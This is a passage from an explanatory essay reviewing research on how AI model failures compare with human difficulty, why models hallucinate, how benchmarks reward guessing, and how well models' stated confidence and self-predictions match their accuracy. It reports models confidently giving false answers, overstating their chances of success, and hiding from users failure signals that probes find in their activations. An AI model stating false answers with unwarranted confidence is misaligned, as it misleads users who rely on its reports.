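The best evidence on the other side comes from computer code. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) compared how well seven small open models and 50 computer science students could predict the exact output of the same 20 short functions. Each function came in five versions that do the same thing when run: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with its order of execution scrambled, and one with both meaningless names and scrambling.

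Le and colleagues found that models trained to reason had significantly more trouble with the tasks that students found harder. For models trained to follow instructions or write code, the correlation with students' difficulty was close to zero. The students' accuracy fell from 40.5% on the original functions to 31.1% on the most disguised ones. SmolLM3-3B, a reasoning model, fell from 45.0% to 33.0%, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63.8% to 56.2%.

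The comparison doesn't quite show that training a model to reason makes its failures more human, because the coding models got nearly everything wrong. CodeLlama, for example, never scored above 13.2% on any version. A model that fails almost everywhere can't fail much more often on hard tasks than on easy ones, whatever its training. Two of the reasoning models also stayed around 5%, so the similarity to people presumably comes from the stronger ones.

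Misleading names lowered the stronger models' accuracy, to 51.8% for the DeepSeek model and 34.2% for SmolLM3, but the most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40.5% to 55.6%. Le and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers pay less attention to names and work from the structure of the code. With only 50 students divided into three levels of experience, the rise could easily be chance. If it is real, the same functions can be hard overall for a model and an expert even though different features of the code mislead them.

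The code study and the work on competition problems seem to disagree, but they may describe different stages of ability. The weakest models fail nearly everything, so their failures have no pattern. Somewhat better models fail where people do, when there is more to keep track of. The strongest models have mostly overcome that difficulty, and their remaining failures may have causes that don't trouble people, such as a changed detail in a familiar puzzle. The Korean exam fits this account, since reasoning made a small model's errors match human difficulty more closely and GPT-5.1's match it less closely.

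This is still a conjecture. The studies used different tasks and different measures of difficulty, and correlations weaken when a model makes few errors. To test it, researchers would need to give many generations of models the same set of questions that people have rated for difficulty. The set would need enough very easy questions that even a strong model makes a useful number of mistakes on them.

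### Will the unevenness last?

In 2022, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said of the mismatch between what people find hard and where models fail that "maybe over time that discrepancy will diminish," according to Universitat Politècnica de València. Zhou and colleagues took their results as evidence that it had not. That was a fair reading of the models they tested, but later models could behave differently.

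The writer Tomas Pueyo has since made a bolder version of the argument. According to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing company, he expects AI ability to grow so far that its jaggedness stops mattering. On this view, once a model surpasses people at everything, it causes no problems by being much better at some tasks than others.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who became interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (ChinaTalk, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, 2025), disagrees. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the transcript of a conference talk, she argues that we should expect AI capabilities "to keep being extremely uneven". She wrote the talk for an audience that leaned towards expecting very powerful AI quite soon, and her view doesn't depend on progress being slow. A model can improve quickly at everything and still improve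 faster at some things than others.

Ethan Mollick also expects jaggedness to persist. He writes in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that AI can be superhuman at diagnosing illnesses but bad at fairly simple visual puzzles or running a vending machine. Winsome Marketing reports that he objects that Pueyo's picture leaves out bottlenecks, the parts of a job that hold up everything else. If a model can do nine steps of a ten-step job, someone still has to do the tenth, however good the model is at the other nine.

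Some weaknesses do go away. Mollick himself notes that mathematics was famously outside the frontier until recently, and models have also become much better at reading clocks. This partly supports Pueyo, but it is weak evidence about failures nobody has found yet, because developers can train for a failure once it is well known.

There is also a more basic reason to doubt that the tasks that are hard for models will come to match those that are hard for people. Melanie Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in *The Yale Review* (unrelated to the notes on Karpathy with the same title), begins with the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski comparing ChatGPT's arrival to that of a space alien that could suddenly talk to us. If it isn't human intelligence, he asked, what is it? People find things hard partly because of limited memory, fatigue and how much practice they've had. Models have different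 limits and different practice, so it would be surprising if tasks ranked in nearly the same order of difficulty for both, and better training could make a model fail less without making it more like us.

### Fewer failures or more predictable ones

Part of this dispute comes from confusing making fewer mistakes with making mistakes that are easier to anticipate. A model can improve in one way without improving in the other.

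Suppose a firm sends 1,000 requests to a model, and its staff would find half of them easy and half of them hard. Model A gets 100 of the hard requests wrong and none of the easy ones. Model B gets 20 wrong in each half. If nobody checks the answers, Model B is clearly better. If the staff check the answers to the 500 hard requests and can reliably spot errors, they catch all of Model A's errors but miss 20 of Model B's. To catch all of Model B's, they would have to check all 1,000 answers. Which model the firm should prefer depends on how much a check costs and how much harm an error does.

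Pueyo's argument is mainly about having fewer failures, and concordance does stop mattering when failures are rare enough. Gemini 3 Pro got only two of the 339 Korean exam questions wrong, so someone with a question from that exam gains little from knowing which two. However, Park and colleagues can't completely rule out that the models had seen worked solutions to these public questions. They found no sign of simple memorisation, since GPT-5 did no worse on an exam held after its training data ended.

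Most users aren't asking exam questions, though, and a near-perfect score on one set of tasks predicts performance only on similar requests. A user who relies on the model's record in a field still has to judge whether a new request is like the ones in that record, and how hard a person would find the request doesn't help them decide. For example, removing the trick from well-known riddles made them easier for people but harder for the models.

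## Why does a model not signal when it is out of its depth?

Users who can't predict which requests a model will get wrong could still rely on it if it warned them. It could decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, or give an honest estimate of its chance of being right. Models can do both, but often don't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

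Only the disagreement between those answers shows that they are guesses, so a user who asks once and sees a single date can't tell that the model is guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They argue that a model will produce falsehoods after this stage even if every sentence it learned from is true. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn them from some sentences and apply them to others. Birthdays follow no pattern, so seeing other people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict Kalai's.

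Albert Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while a less famous person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how much a model has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species on the list. Turing's method puts the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species at about 20%, because the number of species seen once suggests how many remain unseen. By similar reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

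The proof compares writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Any language model can serve as a crude truth test, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The misjudgement rate is how often the truth test is wrong when half the statements are valid and half are errors. V is the number of acceptable responses and E the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, V/E is tiny, because there are two acceptable responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces statements above the threshold with how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the truth test does no better than a coin toss, the misjudgement rate is one half and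 doubling it gives one, so when V/E and δ are small, almost everything the model states on the subject will be false.

The result applies only to models that reproduce the frequencies of their training text. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and neither would one that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for sums and declined everything else. Pretraining therefore explains why a model starts out giving false birthdays, but not why it still gives them after developers have trained it further, partly to stop it from making things up.

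### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A model with even a 5% chance of being right will score better on average by guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, which favours the versions that guess.

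Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, apparently a slip.) A model that is 80% likely to be right then gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. At 70%, it would lose an average of 0.2 points by answering, so it should abstain. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9.

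The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with 4,326 factual questions. The researchers first let four models answer normally. They then had each model answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

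| Model | Right, answering normally | Wrong, answering normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Most users would probably prefer the checked version of GPT-5, which gave less than a third as many wrong answers, but it would score seven points lower on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. When each question included the scoring rule, a version of the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

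### How much do the tests explain?

The experiment shows that ordinary scoring makes a cautious model look worse, but not that developers have trained their models to guess for this reason. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and a company that builds models can decide what to reward in training, whatever the public leaderboards measure.

Some evidence suggests that such a reward would work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) gave models credit for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the view that models guess because training has favoured guessing, though changing the training reward affects a model much more directly than changing a leaderboard does.

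Tests shared by the whole industry don't explain as easily why models differ. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers gave 57 models 200 invented microbe names and allowed them to answer "NA" for species they did not know. The models still categorized the invented species in 33.6% of responses. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, both small models. Developers evidently have a lot of room to make a model more or less willing to guess, despite the leaderboards. But a model that answered "NA" to everything would score perfectly on invented names, so this test doesn't show which models can tell a real microbe from a fake one.

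Rare facts don't explain every hallucination either. Invented books and articles have been among the best-known kinds, yet a real title usually appears in several places because authors publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks may store references badly. That may be right, but it is a different explanation from rarity, which covers errors about birthdays.

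Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that tests reward guessing and that this makes the problem worse, but argues that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination anyway. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of its own research, says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are compatible, since a model that has to answer every question will sometimes be wrong but could avoid those errors if it were allowed to decline. To be useful, though, it has to decline the right questions, which requires a good estimate of how likely it is to answer each one correctly.

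The four models in the experiment did not manage this. When told that an error carried a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model that errors are penalized is therefore not enough. The models either overestimated their chances of being right or did not act on their estimates.

### Error rates in late 2026

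*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test launched in October 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. It covers business, law, health, the humanities, science and software engineering. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that declined every question would score 0. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, although Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

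Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or got only partly right. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong.

With these definitions, we can estimate how the two leading companies' models did on 100 questions. Fable 5.1 got 68 right, and its net score of 46 means it got about 22 wrong. That leaves 10 that it declined or got partly right, and gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's published hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply about 59 right, 5 wrong and 37 declined or partly right (the total is slightly over 100 because of rounding). Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but it also gave over four times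 as many wrong answers.

These questions are hard, and the new version dropped the ones that models had largely mastered, so people asking everyday questions should see fewer errors. Even so, the rates show how differently two of the best models behave when they don't know the answer.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but wasn't among the top three on net score, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right. In a previous edition of the results, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a tiny model that could hardly have known the answers to many expert questions, and it presumably declined nearly all of them.

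Accuracy and hallucination rate can also rise together, in two different ways. If a model declines 40 out of 100 questions, one successor might guess at all 40 and get eight right by luck. Another might have learned the answers to 30 of them and still decline the remaining ten.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 20% |
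| Guesses more | 58 | 42 | 0 | 58% | 100% |
| Knows more | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 50% |

The version that guesses more gives four times as many false answers as the original, while the version that answers more questions correctly gives the same number as the original. The second version's hallucination rate rises only because it has fewer questions left to decline. To know how often to expect a false answer, a user needs the number of wrong answers as well as the hallucination rate.

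GPT-5.5 looked more like the version that guesses. In the April 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, it had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, which implies that it got about 37% of the questions wrong and declined very few. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, 33. Within a few months, the leading score rose to 54, even though the questions were harder.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

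Besides answering or declining, a model can answer and give a number for its confidence. Researchers usually check these numbers with expected calibration error. They sort the model's answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the percentage of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 28 right, which is 70%. The gaps are 15 and 10 percentage points, so the calibration error, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points. Across all 100 answers, average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 73%, a difference of only 5 points, because the model's overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the second partly cancel out.

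Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful warnings. If the model had claimed 73% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but users would not have known which answers to doubt. To be useful, its confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

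In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. Almost all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they scored higher.

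Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues devised one in which only the difficulty changes. They gave a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability came from United States life tables. The models' average stated confidence was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

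Psychologists have found the same hard-easy effect in people. It may simply mean that confidence is a noisy signal. A model that can only partly tell hard questions from easy ones won't lower its confidence enough on the hard ones or raise it enough on the easy ones. Its stated confidence is therefore most inflated on the questions furthest beyond its competence, where users most need a warning.

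The newest models in the study date from 2025, and the stronger ones were already much better calibrated than the average suggests. On the life-expectancy questions, the five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the other six. OpenAI's o3 had a stated confidence of 54.1% and a 54.2% chance of being right. For Claude Haiku 3, the figures were 79.8% and 53.0%.

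I expect current models to do even better on questions like these, but the difficulty of the life-expectancy test is unusually obvious, since anyone can see that guessing within one year is harder than guessing within 20. The car-wash question, by contrast, looks easy whether or not a model will get it right.

Later training may also worsen a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and they note that reinforcement learning can make a model less so. Michael and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, training on their ratings may teach the model to express more confidence.

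### Predicting success before starting

On a long task, a model's estimate of its chance of success is most useful before the work begins. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut showed models 1,140 short programming tasks and asked how likely they were to solve each one before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

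Barkan and colleagues then offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. This is the scoring rule with t = 0.5, so a model should accept a contract only if it is more likely than not to succeed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract, or none, would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

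The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, but it had mostly become more cautious rather than better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many offers and roughly broke even. All the models remained overconfident even after failing about half the time. Their choices made sense given the probabilities they stated, but they took bad contracts because those probabilities were too high.

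Starting work on a task does not reliably help a model judge its chances of success. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps to fix, and asked for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at separating their successes from their failures at the end than at the start. A user who asks a model halfway through a job whether it is going well may get a less accurate answer than at the beginning.

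Reasoning models were no better than the others here, which seems to conflict with the life-expectancy results. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model can work out from general knowledge that a one-year margin is narrow but can't easily tell that it has misunderstood a piece of software. The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for late-2026 models.

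### A distraction in an economics exam

A question can also look easy to a model that has missed what makes it difficult. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Akimitsu tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. He also wrote a second version of each problem, adding an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that left the correct answer unchanged. The added passages lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

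In separate conversations, Akimitsu asked the models to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. He then divided the results into four groups by the rating that a model had given to the original version:

| Model's own rating | Right, original version | Right, with irrelevant passage | Drop, in points | Never solved in the original version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
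| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

Even without the passage, the models' ratings were a poor guide to success. Models did about equally well on the two groups of problems they rated easiest, and clearly worse only on those they rated hardest. With the passage added, they did no better on the problems they had rated easiest than on those in the third group.

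An irrelevant passage does less damage on harder problems partly because models more often fail those problems without it. If a model never solves a problem in its original form, the passage can't make it do worse, and such cases make up about three times as large a share of the hardest group as of the easiest. When Akimitsu left these cases out, the link between rated difficulty and damage weakened and was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the models also lost a larger share of their correct answers on the easiest problems, about 26% compared with 16% on the hardest. Cases that a model never solves in either version can't explain that difference, because they lower the scores with and without the passage in the same proportion. So the pattern is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

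The title claims a bit more than the study measured. Akimitsu collected difficulty ratings, not stated confidence in particular answers. The models did rate the versions with the passage as slightly easier than the originals, but the difference was less than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale and could be chance. The study is a preprint by a single author. Another AI model marked the answers, although a second one agreed with it in 97.6% of the cases it checked.

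The results on written explanations are clearer. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the models gave one in 93.2% of responses to the original problems and 92.4% of responses to the altered ones. The final answer followed from the reasoning shown in 85.9% and 84.6% of responses, respectively, but accuracy fell from 62.2% to 49.1%. Someone who checked only whether the explanation was complete and coherent would see almost no sign of that drop.

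Asking again, which exposed the guesses about Kalai's birthday, would not help much either. Repetition can reveal that a model is guessing at random, but not that it makes the same mistake every time. Akimitsu asked each model every question five times. When he added the passage, models without a reasoning mode repeated their answers slightly more often, even though they were wrong more often. Models that reason by default became slightly less consistent.

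### Reading a model's internal activations

A warning could come from a model's internal computations as well as from what it writes about its chances of being right. Before the model produces the first word of an answer, it computes many thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the answer will be right.

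To build a probe, researchers give the model many questions with known answers, save the activations from the end of each question, and record whether the model answered correctly. The most common kind, the linear probe, uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions match the recorded results as closely as possible. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

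Lugoloobi and colleagues, who used linear probes to compare human and model difficulty, also measured how well the probes separate a model's successes from its failures. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model made for mathematics, a probe on the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.84 across several sets of problems. A classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.64, and one given only its length reached 0.61. The activations therefore contain information about whether the model will fail that a user can't get from the question. Users don't see the activations, and nothing forces the model to express that information in its answer.

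The probe learned from a long list of right and wrong results that the model doesn't have. Information can also be present in a network without affecting what it writes, much as a patient's blood can contain signs of an illness the patient can't feel. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model knows it will fail and hides it.

The probes worked less well when the model reasoned for longer. With GPT-OSS-20B, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% at the low reasoning setting to 92.0% at the high one, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Given one problem that the model solved at the high setting and one that it failed, the probe would identify the failure only 64% of the time. One likely reason is that the outcome depends on a long chain of reasoning that hasn't started when the probe makes its prediction.

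A more complex probe recovered some of the loss at the high setting, reaching 0.76, but at the medium setting it reached only 0.67, slightly below the linear probe. It also failed almost completely at the high setting on a related task, predicting how often the model would solve each problem. These results suggest that some of the information is still there but researchers don't yet have a dependable way to extract it.

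Probes also need access to the model's activations, which the public has for open models but not for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They need many questions with checkable answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues used fairly small models and questions from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Their results don't show that a probe trained on maths problems would give any warning about a tax question.

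Companies have a reason to use probes even if they never show users the results. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes' predictions to choose which of several models should answer each question, using expensive models only when needed. On one set of maths problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. A product built this way would estimate its chance of being right for every question, but could still present every answer in the same confident tone.

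## How do people judge where a model will succeed?

When a model gives no warning that it might fail, users have to judge for themselves where it will succeed. They can't try it on everything, so they generalize from a few requests. Someone who has seen a chatbot answer university physics questions will probably trust it with school arithmetic, but will have learned little about how well it handles questions about Japanese literature.

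After seeing a model's answer to one question, a person revises their estimate of the chance that the model will get another question right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, represent this revision as a human generalization function. The function describes what people believe, so it can be badly wrong about a model whose abilities aren't correlated the way a person's are.

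### How a better model can do worse

A benchmark scores every model on the same fixed list of questions. In ordinary use, each model gets the questions that its users think it can answer, so its accuracy is

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is the share of requests to model f that consist of question x, and t is 1 if the model answers that question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A better model has a higher t on some questions, but it can also change h by encouraging people to ask it questions it can't answer.

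Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The narrow model can do nothing else. The broad model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose users have ten questions of each kind. They correctly conclude that the narrow model can do only arithmetic. After seeing the broad model solve multivariable problems, they assume it can do all mathematics.

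| | Narrow model | Broad model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 10 right | 10 right |
| Single-variable calculus | not asked | 10 wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | not asked | 10 right |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

The broad model can answer everything the narrow one can, and more. It is less accurate in use, but it gives its users 20 right answers instead of 10. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts c points, the broad model scores 20 − 10c and the narrow model scores 10. The broad model is therefore worse only when a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is likely for a drug dose and unlikely for a list of gift ideas.

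Vafa and colleagues also prove that this reversal is possible for almost any pair of models in which one gets right every question the other does. They prove this with hypothetical people who give the better model only a question it gets wrong and the other model only a question it gets right. A better benchmark score therefore can't guarantee better results in use. The proof doesn't establish how often the reversal happens, which depends on how people actually generalize.

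### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey in which respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. Respondents then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgements.

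For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. This made the survey more informative, but people also changed their minds more often than they would have with random pairs.

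The inferences were partly predictable. On 492 further pairs, BERT separated those that changed people's estimates from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the model's first answer was right.

Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. When Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. For example, BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would rarely change people's view of the model's ability in chemistry, but that a wrong answer would do so more often. One respondent explained a judgement by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

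### Do stronger models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the performance of eight models. They scored each expectation with the formula

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where b is the person's estimate that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets how much wrong answers count. With α = 1, the score suits a user who relies on a model when at least 50% sure of it. With α = 99, it suits one who needs to be 99% sure. After rescaling, scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. These are five of the eight models:

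| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.387 | 0.384 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score at 50% and 90%, but at 99% it came last of the eight models, behind much weaker ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. A likely reason is that people mostly see GPT-4 answer correctly, which raises their expectations on every question, including those it will get wrong.

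The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that people generalize in patterned ways. At 99%, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the table has no margins of error, so the order of the models could easily be due to chance. The expectations also came from a BERT simulation, not from people judging these models, and each was based on a single answer, whereas a regular user has seen hundreds.

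The formula also doesn't model what a cautious user would do. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. A score near 0.38 means they gave those answers, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right. A user who needed to be 99% sure would not rely on a model at 60%, so a difference of a point or two at that level would rarely change their decision. Vafa and colleagues got a similar result with a second scoring method, but that method used the same simulated expectations.

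In a small side experiment that did not use the simulation, respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and predicted whether the same source would get another question right. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy when the source was a person, but the relationship was much less clear when it was a language model. This directly supports the idea that people generalize in a way that suits other people better than models, though the experiment covered only two subjects and used answers from only 15 people.

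The models in the main comparison are also several generations old, and later papers have cited the result without retesting it. For example, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites it when warning that people often fail to predict how models generalize. Settling whether stronger models mislead people more would require a replication with current models and people's own estimates, but none seems to have been published.

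### Projecting human difficulty onto a model

The calculus example works because people assume that anyone who can do the harder task can do the easier one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They describe the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI as

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ, the degree of projection, lies between 0 and 1. Someone with λ = 0 would judge the AI by what is hard for the AI, and someone with λ = 1 would judge it exactly like a person. Dreyfuss and Raux don't think projection is simply foolish. People have only a vague idea of what an AI finds difficult, so they fall back on what they know about other people.

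Projection also affects what people learn from each answer. Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. They expect a strong AI to get 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak AI to get 80% and 20% right. Bayes' rule then gives these updated beliefs after a single answer:

| What the person sees | Chance that the AI is strong |
| --- | --- |
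| A hard question right | 75% |
| An easy question right | 54% |
| A hard question wrong | 33% |
| An easy question wrong | 20% |

People lose the most confidence in an AI when it gets an easy question wrong and gain the most when it gets a hard one right. This is sensible if the AI also tends to do better on the questions people find easy. If its errors are unrelated to human difficulty, a mistake on an easy question is no worse a sign than a mistake on a hard one.

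Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people predict ChatGPT's performance, using 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult participant. It failed about a fifth of the questions at each level of difficulty for people. Other participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on particular questions.

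When the share of people who got a question wrong rose by ten percentage points, participants lowered their estimates by an average of 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They evidently realized that ChatGPT was different, since they gave half as much weight to how hard people found a question, but for this model they should have almost ignored it. After seeing one result, they also revised their estimates as the table suggests, losing more confidence after mistakes on easy questions and gaining more after successes on hard ones.

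Whether people would be as wrong about a current model depends on the model. On the Korean entrance exam discussed earlier, the error rate of Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning rose by about 3.2 points for every ten-point rise in the examinees' error rate, the same increase that these participants expected of ChatGPT. For GPT-5.1, the increase was 1.4 points. The two tests aren't closely comparable, but the same amount of projection could be about right for one model and much too strong for another, and most users would have no way of knowing which kind they had.

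People seem to expect AI to share human preferences as well as human difficulties. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made decisions themselves and predicted what a generative AI would choose. Their average predictions were substantially closer to the average human choice than to the AI's choice. These decisions depended on preferences rather than correct answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about how people judge where a model will succeed.

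Researchers can make the same mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) examines studies that use language models in place of human participants, and warns that human-like answers lead researchers to expect the models to generalize as people do. For example, a person who can define a metaphor can normally recognize one, but a model may define it well and then fail to pick out metaphors from a set of examples.

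### Strange mistakes cost more trust

Projection can also make people trust a model too little. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org that answers questions about pregnancy and childcare. Dewey is usually accurate but sometimes answers a different question from the one asked. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat and an answer about the best brand of baby food would be equally useless, but the second would be much stranger because a person would be unlikely to misread the question that way.

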